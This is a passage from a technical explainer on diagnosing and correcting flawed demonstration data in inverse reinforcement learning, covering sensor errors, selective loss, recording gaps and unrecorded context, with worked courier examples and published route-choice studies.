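A variable from outside the file can help identify the fault if it predicts which action the demonstrator took. Suppose 119 of the courier's 1,000 walks cross the lawn, and 300 of the 1,000 were on wet days. If weather made no difference, about 36 of the lawn walks would fall on wet days. If none of them do, the courier almost certainly takes the weather into account.

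Ziebart and colleagues found that route choices often depended on conditions such as the time of day and the weather. They asked 21 students to choose among marked routes under six conditions, including rush hour and fresh snow. On the journey the students knew best, six picked the same route every time, eleven used two routes and four used three. A dataset that omitted the hour and the weather would therefore make 15 of the 21 look inconsistent. For the taxi drivers, adding the time of day, day of the week and traffic reports raised the accuracy of predicted turns from 91.0% to 93.2%. The remaining errors could come from inconsistency or from other missing context. The drivers also rated sporting events and weather as influences on their routes, and the added variables covered neither directly.

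This check cannot find context that nobody can recover, such as what a passenger asked for. Minimum-perturbation IRL, from Benac and colleagues, addresses that case by estimating from the behaviour how much information is missing. The check is also harder to apply when positions are continuous, because no two states match exactly and the analyst has to choose a tolerance for matching them. If the tolerance is too wide, real differences between states will look like missing context.

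### Variation between and within demonstrations

The fourth check separates two faults that had the same effect on the pooled share. Each recording now covers a whole round past ten lawns, with an independent choice at each. In one file, the camera misreads 20% of the courier's choices. In the other, the camera makes no errors, but 20% of the rounds are the gardener's. Both files have a pavement share of 72.8%, which is an average of 7.28 pavement choices per round.

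In the misread file, every choice has the same 72.8% chance of appearing as pavement, whatever happens in the rest of the round. The variance of the count is therefore

10 × 0.728 × 0.272 ≈ 2.0

In the mixed file, the courier's rounds average 8.81 pavement choices and the gardener's 1.19. Each person's own rounds vary by 10 × 0.881 × 0.119 ≈ 1.05, and the difference between the two people adds much more:

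1.05 + 0.8 × 0.2 × (8.81 − 1.19)² ≈ 10.3

With 100 rounds, the variance in the misread file would be between about 1.4 and 2.5 in 95% of samples, so a variance of 10.3 is easy to recognise. The files also look different on a histogram, because about 195 of every 1,000 rounds in the mixed file have three or fewer pavement choices, compared with about six in the misread file.

The pooled share ignores which choices came from the same recording. Independent misreadings affect choices one at a time, but a different demonstrator changes all ten choices in a round together. For m choices per demonstration and a pooled share q,

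variance = m·q(1 − q) + m(m − 1)·V

where V measures how much the underlying pavement share differs from one demonstration to the next. With one choice per demonstration, the last term is zero whatever V is. Both files then have a variance of 0.2, and the check cannot separate them.

The variance test also fails when a sensor fault lasts for a whole recording. Suppose someone sets up the camera back to front on 20% of the rounds, so that it swaps the two routes. A swapped courier round has a pavement share of 11.9%, the same as the gardener's, and the variance is again 10.3. The histogram is also identical. Only a record of which device and person produced each round can help here, by showing whether the odd rounds are linked to a camera or to a person. Weather that lasts all day can also raise the variance.

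A variance of 2.0 does not rule out a fault either, since an accurate record of a courier with a gap of 0.99 would produce the same figure. A variance well below 2.0 can indicate a change of task. If the courier makes every round but runs an errand with the gardener's preferences at the last two lawns, the pooled share is still 72.8%, but the variance is only 1.05. Tabulating the choices by their position in the round would reveal the change.

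*Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations* (Sojib and Begum, 2024) automates a related comparison for robot tasks. The method fits one policy to the whole pool while also fitting a weight between 0 and 1 for each demonstration, and the analyst sets the share of demonstrations to keep. Demonstrations whose actions the policy predicts badly get low weights. The method assumes that correct demonstrations are in the majority and resemble each other more than incorrect ones do. The gardener's rounds break the second assumption because they are as alike as the courier's, so the method depends on the courier's rounds being in the majority.

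A demonstration's low weight does not show what caused the fault. In Sojib and Begum's data, the incorrect demonstrations come both from users who struggled with the controls and from people who deliberately threw the object away. If the cause is that some people were doing another task, clustering can sort the demonstrations by aim.

### Impossible movements and known routes

The fifth check is for transitions that could not have happened. Newson and Krumm reject any route between two readings that would require a speed above 50 metres per second or more than three times the speed limit. They also reject routes at least 2,000 metres longer than the straight line between the readings. If no route remains, the path breaks, and their program deletes the readings on either side of the break until the path reconnects. If the break grows beyond 180 seconds, the program splits the trip in two.

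These repairs remove only about 100 of 4,605 readings, but they can hide useful evidence. If a long tunnel in slow traffic breaks the signal, splitting the data there falsely records the tunnel entrance as a destination. It is therefore better to count and map the breaks before repairing them.

An impossible transition shows that something is wrong, but the error may be in the map. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) describes a road in Nottingham that the map marked as private because of a gate, although the gate was never closed. The paper's largest model had a separate reward parameter for every road segment, and it learned a large positive reward for that segment. In Spokane, it learned a large negative reward for a segment that the map wrongly marked as drivable. Both rewards reflected map errors rather than drivers' preferences. Extreme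 rewards on single roads can therefore help locate map errors, although a road may also have an extreme reward because of something real that the features omit.

Passing this check is weak evidence of accuracy. If a camera records an entire walk across the lawn as a walk along the pavement, the recorded walk is still physically possible. Similarly, a constant five-metre error in position leaves every speed unchanged.

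The sixth check measures such errors by recording a task whose course is already known. Newson and Krumm drove a planned route of about 80 kilometres around Seattle in two hours, logging 7,531 positions at one per second. They used their own matching program to assign the positions to roads and corrected its mistakes by hand. They then estimated the standard deviation of the GPS error from the median distance between a reading and the correct road:

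σ = 1.4826 × median distance = 4.07 metres

Using the median prevents a few wild readings from dominating the estimate. But the estimate uses only the distance from each reading to the nearest point on the road, because the car's exact position along the road was unknown. It therefore largely misses errors along the direction of travel. It would also count a constant sideways offset as random scatter, so the signed errors need a separate plot.

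The result of such a test applies to the device and places tested. Mapzen's *A "data-driven" approach to improving map-matching, Part II* nevertheless adopted 4.07 as the default for another system. For the courier, someone should walk both actual routes, under the trees and past the camera, because the misreading rates may differ. A hundred staged walks on one route would measure a 10% rate with a standard error of about three percentage points, and the learner could use that rate in its observation model.

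| Symptom | Likely fault | Rival explanation | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour changes when a device changes | Sensor error | A real change of habit, perhaps seasonal | Run the old and new devices together |
| Gaps cluster at one place or around one action | Selective loss | A device that failed there by chance | Compare survival rates by route, using a different type of sensor |
| The same recorded state leads to different actions | Unrecorded context | An inconsistent demonstrator | Look for an outside variable that predicts the action in new demonstrations |
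| Demonstrations differ much more than independent choices would | Data from other tasks | A sensor fault or context that lasts a whole recording | Group the odd demonstrations by person, device and day |
| Impossible speeds or jumps | Sensor error | A wrong map or clock | Visit the place, or record it with another device |
| A known route always appears shifted the same way | Systematic sensor error | A map that is itself offset | Repeat with another device against surveyed points |

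### The Pittsburgh taxi trips

The taxi data in Ziebart and colleagues' maximum-entropy work show how much can happen to data between the sensor and the learner. Twenty-five Yellow Cab drivers covered over 100,000 miles around Pittsburgh in more than 3,000 hours. Their loggers took a reading every 6 to 10 seconds while the cab was moving.

Ziebart and colleagues fitted the readings to the road network with a particle filter, which simulates many vehicles on the roads and concentrates on those that best match the readings. A motion model based on how drivers' speeds changed moves the simulated vehicles. An observation model gives the probability of each reading at a given true position, using a Laplace distribution, which allows for more large errors than a bell curve does. The pipeline had an observation model, but the learner received only the fitted routes and treated them as the truth.

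They then cut the traces into trips wherever a cab had moved slowly or stood still for long enough. They note that this is hard with taxis, because letting out a passenger may take no longer than waiting at a traffic light. A missed drop-off joins two trips, so the first passenger's destination looks like a detour on the way to the second's. Cutting at a traffic light creates a destination that nobody wanted. A taximeter log could have served as a second sensor.

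This gave about 13,000 trips. Ziebart and colleagues discarded roughly 30% of them because they had fewer than ten road segments, were too cyclic or were too noisy. They used 20% of the rest for training and 80%, or 7,403 trips, for testing. They give a single figure for all three reasons, and each of the three could depend on what the driver was trying to do or which road the driver chose:

- *Short trips.* The rule counts segments, not miles. Motorways have few junctions, so a motorway trip has fewer segments than an equally long trip through side streets and is more likely to disappear. The model also learned a cost of 1.4 seconds for every segment. Near the threshold, the rule removes routes with few segments and keeps those with many, which would tend to make that cost look smaller than it is.
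- *Cyclic trips.* A driver looking for a fare may circle the same blocks. Removing those loops takes out data from another task, which is desirable, but it may also remove a passenger's errand with several stops. Searches for a fare that happen not to form loops stay in the file.
- *Noisy trips.* If GPS fails more often in tunnels and among tall buildings, the filter removes more of the trips that went through them. Drivers would then appear to avoid those roads.

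Suppose two routes between the same places are equally popular, and the filter removes 20% of the trips on one and 40% on the other, for a total loss of 30%. The learner would then infer a reward gap of ln(0.8/0.6) ≈ 0.29 where none exists. The published figures don't show whether the discards were this uneven.

Performance on the test trips cannot answer the question, because those trips went through the same filtering. The model's predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the drivers' real routes, compared with 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. This is good evidence that the learned reward predicts the surviving trips. To learn about the discarded trips, one could compare them with the surviving ones by hour, district and road type, then refit the reward, turning off one filter at a time.

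### Google Maps and newer routing data

Barnes and colleagues used far more data, with 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation, but prepared it similarly. They matched GPS readings to roads with a hidden Markov model, the same type of method as Newson and Krumm's, and removed trips with loops, poor GPS quality or unusual length. People with at least five years' experience curating routing databases guided the cleaning. Barnes and colleagues do not say what share of trips they removed.

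Unlike the taxi filter, which removed short trips, this one removed long trips. If "unusually long" means long for the journey, the filter removes trips where drivers accepted a big detour to avoid something, which are direct evidence of their preferences. If it means long in kilometres, the filter mainly removes long-distance travel.

The trips were recorded while the app was giving drivers directions, so the routes may partly reflect what earlier routing software recommended. The dataset also leaves out trips that drivers knew well enough to make without help. Removing users' identities makes it harder to compare variation between drivers with variation within each driver's trips.

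The dataset probably also has unrecorded context. The model used travel times estimated from historical traffic, while drivers could respond to the congestion in front of them. A driver who left a blocked main road for a side street would appear to prefer the side street. Barnes and colleagues split the data by date, which tests whether the reward predicts later trips, but both halves lack the same context.

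The learned reward raised the share of exactly predicted driving routes by 15.9% relative to a hand-tuned baseline. But Barnes and colleagues warn that the reward will still include some preferences users do not have, despite considerable data cleaning.

More recent work uses other types of record, so different checks matter most. Tran and colleagues describe studies from 2024 to 2026 that learned rewards from mobile-phone signals and from travel surveys, including one in Singapore. Phone signals give much coarser positions than GPS, so a known journey is especially useful for measuring the error. Survey respondents may forget or leave out short trips, and phone traces from some of them could show which trips are missing.

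## Gaps in the recording

When steps are missing from a trajectory, the recording usually still shows where the demonstrator was before and after the gap. A learner can ignore the gap and fit the rest, estimate what happened in it, or add up the probabilities of everything that could have happened. Ignoring the gap is easiest, and it reduces accuracy less than one might expect when steps are missing at random. If the demonstrator's choices affect which steps are missing, none of these approaches is enough by itself.

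### Fitting only what was seen

Much of the early work on gaps concerns a robot observing other robots. In Bogert and Doshi's patrolling problem, a robot watches two patrollers from a fixed vantage point and then tries to get past them to a goal. It can see part of the building perfectly but none of the rest, a limitation roboticists call *occlusion*. To avoid the patrollers, it must predict where they go when they are out of view, so it infers a reward for each patroller and computes the behaviour that reward would produce.

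Bogert (2016) warns in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Applications* that deleting the hidden states from the learner's model distorts the learned reward, because a patroller may earn reward in the hidden area or need to pass through it. *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2018) summarises Bogert and Doshi's first solution, which keeps the hidden states in the model but leaves them out when comparing simulated and recorded trajectories. The learner simulates complete behaviour, then totals the features of both sets of trajectories over the visible states only.

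The courier example shows why recorded and simulated walks need the same treatment. Suppose trees hide 35 of the 70 metres across the lawn, and 119 of 1,000 walks cross it. The camera then records an average of 4.2 metres of grass per walk instead of 8.3. A learner that compares the 4.2 metres with complete simulated walks estimates half the true crossing rate and a gap of 2.76. If it ignores the same 35 metres in the simulated walks, it recovers the true gap of 2.

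With this method, several rewards may match the visible behaviour equally well and differ only in what they predict for the hidden area. The usual gradient no longer applies, so Bogert used a slower search that tries different weights and compares the results. The hidden area must also be the same in every trajectory, which rules out a moving camera.

Bogert tested the method on random decision problems with six states and four actions, using ten trajectories of ten steps. Bogert measured *inverse learning error*, which is how much value an agent loses, under the true reward, by acting on the learned reward instead of acting as the demonstrator does. The error rose smoothly as Bogert hid more states. In the patrol experiments, the robot's success rate rose almost linearly with the accuracy of its predictions.

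Researchers who study route choice drop gaps differently, keeping only pairs of road links that are consecutive on the route and both recorded. If the choice model is correct and the chance of losing a step is unrelated to the choice made there, this does not bias the estimate. But it can discard most of the data. If each link has an independent 50% chance of going missing, only a quarter of the consecutive pairs remain, and at 90% only one in a hundred does.

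### Filling the gaps with expectation maximisation

Bogert later worked with Lin, Doshi and Kulić on a method that estimates the missing steps. It uses expectation maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating hidden quantities and refitting the model to those estimates. Write Y for the recorded part of a trajectory, Z for one possible way to complete it, and w⁽ᵗ⁾ for the current reward weights. The expectation step computes a target for each feature k:

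φ̂ₖ⁽ᵗ⁾ = Σ_Y P̃(Y) · Σ_Z P(Z | Y, w⁽ᵗ⁾) · φₖ(Y, Z)

P̃(Y) is the share of the data whose recorded part is Y, and φₖ(Y, Z) is the total of feature k over the completed trajectory. Each possible completion counts in proportion to its probability under the current reward. The maximisation step then runs ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, treating these totals as recorded data, to get new weights. The two steps repeat until the weights converge.

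Suppose the courier's camera cuts out between the gate and the office door on 400 of 1,000 walks. Of the other 600 walks, 529 are on the pavement and 71 are on the lawn. The learner starts from a gap of 0, so it assigns 200 of the hidden walks to each route, and refitting gives a gap of 0.99. With that gap, it assigns about 292 of the hidden walks to the pavement, and refitting gives 1.52. The next estimate is 1.79, and the sequence approaches 2.01.

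The 600 complete walks alone give the same estimate. The hidden walks add nothing because both routes end at the same door, so the courier's reappearance there is no evidence about the route. EM improves on dropping the gaps only when something in the record depends on what happened during the gap, such as where the courier reappears or how much time passed.

EM also converges slowly when much of the data is missing. In the example, each round moves the estimated pavement share 60% of the way to its final value, because 60% of the walks are complete. If only 10% were complete, each round would move it 10% of the way. The expectation step can also take a lot of computation, because there are many ways to fill in the missing steps. With |S_h| hidden states, |A| actions and t missing steps, Bogert counts (|S_h| · |A|)ᵗ possible completions. Five hidden states, four actions and ten missing steps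 give about ten trillion, although many of these are physically impossible.

For longer gaps, Bogert replaced the full sum with Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws one missing state or action at a time given its neighbours. The result is approximate, and the usual sign that EM has converged is no longer reliable, so Bogert fixed the number of rounds in advance.

EM never lowers the likelihood of the recorded data between rounds if its steps are exact. It can still stop at a local optimum, where no small change improves the fit but a very different reward would. Bogert therefore restarted it from several random sets of weights and kept the solution with the highest entropy.

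In a simulation, a drone watched a fugitive cross a grid towards a safe sector while foliage hid part of the ground. When the foliage covered the last column, which contained both the safe sector and a penalty sector, maximum-entropy IRL with the hidden states deleted had a very large error. EM and the visible-states method did about equally well. When the drone moved, the hidden area changed from one trajectory to the next. Only EM could use this data, and its error fell with more trajectories.

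Arora and colleagues adapted EM to data that arrive in batches, such as observations of an ongoing patrol. After each batch, they average the new feature totals with the old ones, weighted by the number of trajectories. In simulated patrols, this learned about as well as rerunning EM on all the data, in much less time. However, the method does not use the improved reward to re-estimate missing data in earlier batches, so poor early estimates remain in the average until later data dilute them.

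### Adding up every possible route

EM improves the likelihood of the recorded data without computing it directly. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data*, Mai, Low and colleagues (2019) set out to compute it. They assign a gap between states u and v the probability of getting from u to v by any route. This is marginalisation, which means summing over every possible value of what is hidden instead of guessing one. Marginal MAP estimation also sums over the hidden values, but within a Bayesian posterior, and then picks the most probable reward.

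Listing the routes is hopeless in a real road network, especially since a driver can go round a block any number of times. But routes that pass through the same junction share everything that can happen after it. Let h(s) be the probability of reaching v from state s. Then

h(v) = 1, and h(s) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s) · h(s′) for every other state s

P(s′ | s) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under the current reward. There is one linear equation per state, and a computer can solve thousands of them together.

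Suppose a driver at junction A goes to B with probability 0.6 and otherwise takes a road to the destination that avoids V. From B, the driver continues to V with probability 0.75 and turns back to A with probability 0.25. If h is the probability of reaching V from a given junction, then h(A) = 0.6 · h(B) and h(B) = 0.75 + 0.25 · h(A), so h(A) is about 0.53. This probability includes drivers who go back and forth between A and B several times before reaching V.

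Solving a separate system for each gap would be slow if the file had thousands of gaps. Mai and colleagues therefore combine all gaps from trips with the same destination:

(I − Q)Π = D

Q contains the transition probabilities, I is the identity matrix, and D has one column per gap, marking where the gap starts. The entry of Π for the gap's end is supposed to be the probability of reaching it. A computer can factorise I − Q once and reuse the result for every column and for the gradients used in fitting. With T features, the calculation requires solving T + 1 linear systems per destination, however many gaps there are.

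### Loops in the road network

This method can work on networks with cycles, which almost every city has. The first theorem in the 2019 paper covers an earlier step, in which the learner computes how valuable each state is. It lists a cycle-free network as one condition, but also gives a second condition that is enough on its own. For every state, the exponentiated rewards of the possible moves, weighted by their probabilities, must add up to less than 1.

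At a junction with three exits that each have a reward of −1.2, the sum is 3e^(−1.2) ≈ 0.90, and the condition holds. At a reward of −1, the sum is about 1.10, and the condition fails. Giving every road a negative reward is therefore not always enough, because the rewards must be negative enough to offset the number of exits. Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still work when a condition fails at one junction. Tran and colleagues give the more general requirement that travellers eventually reach the destination and that no cycle is infinitely attractive.

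The system for the gaps also has a unique solution when there are cycles, as long as every trip eventually ends, but the solution is not always the probability of arrival. Suppose that drivers who reach V in the example go on to the destination with probability 0.6 and return to B with probability 0.4. The combined system then gives 0.82 for the gap from A to V, although only 53% of drivers ever reach V. The 0.82 is the expected number of visits to V, so a driver who passes V twice counts twice. The 2019 paper's system for a single gap gives 0.64, which counts visits to V before any return to A.

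All three figures agree if nobody can visit a state twice. Otherwise, if r is the probability of returning to v after leaving it,

expected visits = probability of arrival / (1 − r)

When drivers return often, the expected number of visits can exceed 1, so it is not a valid probability. Using it as a likelihood also favours weights under which drivers circle back, because a larger r raises the score. Dividing by the expected number of visits to v for a driver who starts there corrects this. In the example, 0.82 divided by 1.55 gives 0.53 again. The divisors come from the same factorised matrix.

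A follow-up paper, *Estimation of Recursive Route Choice Models with Incomplete Trip Observations* (Mai, Bui and colleagues, 2022), uses the correct equations for a single gap, the ones for h(s) above, but its combined step for many gaps again counts visits. This probably has little effect on its results, because no trip in its data used the same road link twice, and a reward that fits such trips should make loops rare. The method would need the correction for patrols or delivery rounds, which can use the same link more than once.

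### Tests on 1,832 car trips

The 2019 experiment used 1,832 trips on a network of 7,288 road links. Mai and colleagues describe them as taxi trips, while the 2022 paper describes its 1,832 trips as car journeys in Borlänge, Sweden. The reward had four features, including travel time, left turns and U-turns. Mai and colleagues kept the first and last links of each trip and removed one run of consecutive links in between. The missing probability set the expected share of the links in between that were removed. They repeated the removal ten times at each missing probability and scored each learned reward by the log-likelihood it gave to the complete trips.

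The methods hardly differed when the probability of missing data was below 0.4. As the probability rose towards 0.9, exact summation performed clearly better than the other methods, and its results varied least. EM did worse than ignoring the gaps.

The EM version in this test searched for routes across each gap only up to a fixed depth of five or eight links, and left the gap out if it found none. The trips average about 20 link choices, so a missing probability of 0.4 removes seven or eight links from a typical trip, and 0.9 removes about 17. A search of depth eight can bridge a 17-link gap only if a much shorter route exists. It would then fill the gap with that shortcut and give the driver's real route a probability of zero. The search therefore introduces a selective loss that was not in the data, and the learner trains on too many direct routes.

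Ignoring the gaps avoids this error. Since Mai and colleagues removed links at random, the remaining pairs of links were still a fair sample of drivers' choices. The experiment therefore shows that truncating the search does harm, but it is not evidence against EM with a complete expectation step, which has the same target as exact summation.

The 2022 study removed links independently of one another and compared the same three approaches on 90 incomplete datasets. Its EM version sampled five routes for each gap instead of searching to a fixed depth. The table shows how far each method's average log-likelihood fell below the −2,646.1 obtained by fitting the complete data.

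| Share of links removed | Ignoring the gaps | EM with five sampled routes | Exact summation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| 70% | 8.8 | 7.9 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 14.4 | 15.6 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 32.9 | 23.3 | 6.8 |

Exact summation did best at every level of missing data, but the differences were small until most of the data were gone. Even with 90% of links removed, ignoring the gaps lowered the log-likelihood by only about 1.2%. A small fraction of the data is enough to estimate the four weights because the complete file contains more than 37,000 link choices.

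EM performed worse than ignoring the gaps at every removal rate up to 50%, so long gaps cannot be the only reason. One possible cause is that the expectation step, as written, draws routes according to their probability under the current reward and then weights them by that probability again. With two possible routes and many draws, a route that should count for 80% would count for 94%. Correcting the weights would be a simple improvement to try before abandoning EM.

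Mai and colleagues also fitted a more flexible model, in which the randomness of drivers' choices varies from link to link. It scored −2,162.3 on the complete data, far better than the simple model. But with only 10% of links removed, its score fell by 96 points even under exact summation, and with 80% removed it scored slightly worse than the simple model. They attribute this to the flexible model's more complicated form. A shortage of data seems unlikely to explain the drop at 10%, because the simple model lost only 0.2 points there. The flexible model's likelihood can have several peaks, so the optimiser may have stopped at a poor one.

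EM was faster than exact summation when few links were missing, up to 20% for the simple model and 30% for the flexible one. Beyond that, EM's running time grew quickly as it sampled more routes, while the time for exact summation stayed about the same.

### When the loss depends on the route

In both experiments the researchers removed links at random. Filling in gaps or summing over them does not correct for selective loss unless the learner also models how the loss happens.

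In the earlier example, the parked vans leave records of about 441 pavement walks and 119 lawn walks out of 1,000, which lowers the gap from 2 to 1.31. If the learner knows that half of the pavement walks are hidden, it can count each recorded one twice, which restores the ratio of 881 to 119 and the gap of 2. In general, each recorded walk should have a weight of 1/k, where k is the chance that a walk of that type is recorded. With two routes, this is the same as subtracting ln(k₁/k₂), the bias from the formula for selective loss, from the estimated gap.

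The accuracy of the result depends on the estimate of k. If the learner estimates that 60% of pavement walks survive when the true figure is 50%, it gets a gap of 1.82. Weighting also adds no evidence. If the vans hid 90% of the pavement walks, the learner would count each of the remaining 88 ten times. Software that treats these as 880 real walks would report a standard error of 0.10 instead of the correct 0.14. Weighting also can't restore a route that never appears in the file.

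From a delivery log that lists all 1,000 visits, the learner could tell that 440 walks are missing, but not which way the courier went on them. EM with no model of the vans assumes that the missing walks resemble the recorded ones, so its estimate stays at 1.31. If the learner is also told that only pavement walks can go missing, EM assigns all 440 to the pavement and its estimate becomes 2. Exact summation also gives 2 if it includes this fact.

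Even without such knowledge, the log puts bounds on the gap. It would be −0.24 if all the missing walks were on the lawn and 2 if all were on the pavement. The log is consistent with any value in between, and a second sensor or a period without the vans would narrow the range. Tran and colleagues therefore treat missing trips and selection as part of the observation model, which the learner must specify along with the reward.

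### Missing actions

Sometimes every position is in the file but the actions are not. On a road network this rarely matters, because moving from one link to the next reveals the turn. If actions have uncertain outcomes, the learner can sum over them:

P(s′ | s) = Σ_a π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

Here π is the demonstrator's policy. This helps only if the actions have different effects. If two actions lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, recorded positions can't show which one the demonstrator prefers, no matter how many there are.

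Bogert tested EM on a case with very little evidence about the action. A person sorted 24 balls, which stood in for fruit, into two bins. Half were hard ping-pong balls and half were soft clay balls that needed gentle handling. The recordings captured the hand's position but not its grip force. Gentle grips took slightly longer on average than firm ones, but the times overlapped considerably. Bogert gave the learner a model of how long each type of grip takes, so that the expectation step could estimate which one the person had used.

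A robot arm then sorted the balls using each learned reward. It had a 10% chance of dropping a ball with a gentle grip and a 1% chance with a firm one, so it gripped firmly unless the reward favoured gentleness. With the reward from ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, it damaged 11 balls. With the visible-states method, it damaged five and dropped three because it handled one type of hard ball gently. With EM, it damaged none and dropped one, the same as when the learner received the true grips. The test was small, and its success depended on the model of grip times.

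The grip was on the learner's list of possible actions, whereas the variables that Benac and colleagues study are unlisted. Other methods do not use actions at all. In their 2026 review, Tran and colleagues describe some that match how often the demonstrator moves from each state to every other state. These methods can reproduce the behaviour, but Tran and colleagues caution that matching these frequencies alone does not identify what travellers prefer.

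### Irregular timing and early endings

The same review recommends summing over possible routes when location readings are irregular or ambiguous, instead of treating a single reconstructed route as correct. (Two of its three authors also worked on the 2022 study.) The review counts inference from incomplete trajectories among the better-demonstrated uses of these methods in transport. There is less evidence about how travellers respond to real changes, such as new tolls, so good predictions from incomplete data do not yet show that the learned reward would still predict travellers' choices after such a change.

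Time stamps can add information that Mai and colleagues' sum leaves out. At 1.4 metres per second, the courier needs 50 seconds to cross the lawn and 71 to take the pavement. If the recording cuts out with the courier at the gate and resumes 50 seconds later with them at the door, they almost certainly crossed the grass. The probability of reaching the door is 1 in either case, so exact summation without the time extracts no information from this gap. If each move takes one time step and n steps passed, the learner should sum only over routes with n steps. Their total probability is an entry in the nth power of the transition matrix.

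The length of a route matters even without time stamps. If each link goes missing independently with probability p, a route with m hidden links disappears completely with probability pᵐ. At p = 0.1, a given two-link route is a tenth as likely to disappear as a given one-link route. The sum should include the factor pᵐ, but the 2022 method omits it, although its test data lost links in this way.

A recording that stops early has a gap at the end. In Bogert's fugitive simulation, trajectories lasted only five steps, and some ended before the fugitive reached either of the special sectors. Even with no foliage, EM and ordinary maximum-entropy IRL had larger errors than the visible-states method. According to Bogert, the first two methods could not connect the fugitive's movements to a goal that was absent from the trajectory.

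Matching feature totals can fail completely on such data. If every recording of the courier stops after 60 metres, no mixture of complete routes can match the average recorded distance, because the shortest complete route is 70 metres. The weights then keep growing without settling. The learner can avoid this by cutting off the simulated walks at the same point.

If a recording is missing its ending but the destination is known, the learner can fit the recorded steps one at a time. The value of each step already includes everything that should follow, so the missing ending does no harm. If the destination is unknown, the learner can sum over the plausible ones, weighted by how common they are, but it should not treat the last recorded position as the goal. Models that estimate progress from video face a similar problem when a clip ends before the task does.

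Both remedies assume that the recording stopped for reasons unrelated to the route. If the courier's phone often runs out of battery on longer walks, complete recordings of the longer pavement route will be rarer than those of the lawn. Discarding the incomplete recordings would then make the courier seem to like the lawn more than they do. Keeping them solves the problem if the first steps show which way the courier went.

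## Circumstances the demonstrator knew and the record omits

A dataset can include every position, action and time stamp but omit the circumstance that decided the choice. It still looks complete, because a variable that nobody thought to record leaves no blank cells. In the treatment example from Benac and colleagues, 25% of patients correctly received Treatment A because they had low blood pressure, but the data omit blood pressure. Ordinary IRL can therefore count those treatment decisions as bad.

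Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the learner infers that B's reward exceeds A's by ln(75/25) ≈ 1.10. This gap reflects how common low blood pressure is, not how well either treatment works. If 60% of the patients had low blood pressure, the same doctors would produce a gap of −0.41, and A would appear better.

### The courier in wet and dry weather

Suppose that half of all days are wet. On wet days the courier's reward gap is 4, and on dry days it is 0. The courier then takes the pavement on 98.2% of wet-day walks and 50% of dry-day walks, or 74.1% overall. A learner without the weather infers a gap of

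ln(0.741/0.259) ≈ 1.05

The inferred gap matches neither day's gap nor their average of 2, because the file averages the probabilities instead of the gaps. The probability hardly rises once the gap is large, so even if the courier hated wet grass ten times as much, the inferred gap would only reach ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

The inferred gap also depends on how often it rains. With four wet days in five it would be 2.05, and with one in five it would be 0.39. An analyst who compared two cities might conclude that couriers in the rainier one care more about keeping off the grass, even though couriers in both cities have the same preferences.

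The result is different if the courier doesn't know about the water either. Suppose a sprinkler soaks the far side of the lawn on half of all days, and the courier can't see it from the gate. The gaps are still 4 and 0, but the courier has to choose by their average. The courier therefore takes the pavement 88.1% of the time, whether or not the lawn is wet, and the learner correctly infers an average gap of 2. Benac and colleagues distinguish this kind of partial observation from unrecorded context.

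Information that neither the demonstrator nor the learner has is harmless only if it does not affect the action. For example, a gust of wind might push a cycling courier onto the grass and also slow the ride. The gust is then a *confounder*, something that affects both an action and its result. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, distinguish two kinds of confounder, noise hidden from both the expert and the learner and variables that only the expert saw.

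If the courier's file has dates, an analyst can look up the weather, fit a separate gap for each type of day and recover 4 and 0, but someone first has to suspect that the weather matters.

### The smallest change that explains the choices

When nobody knows what is missing, minimum-perturbation IRL estimates how much context it would take to make the behaviour look optimal. Benac and colleagues attach a set of numbers zₙ to each trajectory n, standing for all the context missing from it, and look for the smallest set that explains the actions:

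minimise Σₙ ‖zₙ‖ subject to Σₙ,ₜ d(aₙₜ, π(zₙ, xₙₜ)) ≤ ζ

Here xₙₜ is the recorded state at time t, aₙₜ is the recorded action, π is the best policy under the reward, d is the mismatch between the recorded action and the policy, and ζ is the total mismatch allowed. If every zₙ is zero, this is ordinary IRL. At the other extreme, zₙ could list all the actions in the trajectory, which would match them perfectly without explaining them.

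The context enters through the reward:

r(zₙ, x, a) = r̄(x, a) + Σₖ κ(x, μₖ) · zₙ,ₖ,ₐ

The shared reward r̄ is the same for every trajectory. Each κ is a bump that equals 1 at its centre μₖ and fades with distance, so zₙ,ₖ,ₐ is extra reward for action a near one place, on trajectory n only. The method then runs as follows:

1. Set all the z values to zero and fit r̄ with maximum causal entropy IRL. There is no model of the environment, so a penalty keeps the estimated action values consistent with the rewards and the recorded next states.
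2. Freeze r̄, so that any further improvement has to come from something specific to a trajectory.
3. Fit the z values, the bump centres and the action values together, with a penalty on the size of z. Another penalty holds the action values at z = 0 close to those from the first step. Otherwise they could absorb the unexplained behaviour themselves.
4. Add up the absolute z values in each trajectory and average over trajectories.

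The penalty applies once per trajectory, so a circumstance that affects many decisions near one place costs no more than one that affects a single decision. Suppose each recording covers a whole day with many walks past the lawn. The first step finds the gap of 1.05. Adding 2.95 on wet days and subtracting 1.05 on dry days restores the gaps of 4 and 0, and the average size of these changes is 2. (In practice, the penalty would make them somewhat smaller.)

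The size of z is meaningful only if its scale is fixed. If the reward contained a term φ·z with a free weight φ, the learner could make z arbitrarily small and increase φ to compensate, without changing any reward or choice. Fixing the height of the bumps at 1 prevents this, because each z is then an amount of reward.

The unit of reward also has to be held constant. Benac and colleagues use a Boltzmann model and keep τ, the inverse of β, at 0.3 throughout. Doubling τ would double the change in reward needed to produce the same choices. An analyst can therefore compare the sizes of reward changes between versions of one dataset, but a change of 2 has no general meaning.

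### Navigation, chemotherapy and intensive care

Benac and colleagues tested the method on three navigation tasks, a cancer simulator and real intensive-care records. The accuracy figures for navigation cover only the places where the hidden context matters.

| Task | What the learner lacks or sees | Accuracy, ordinary IRL | Accuracy with perturbations | Average size of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Lacks one fact, for one turn | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
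| Navigation | Lacks one fact, for two turns | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
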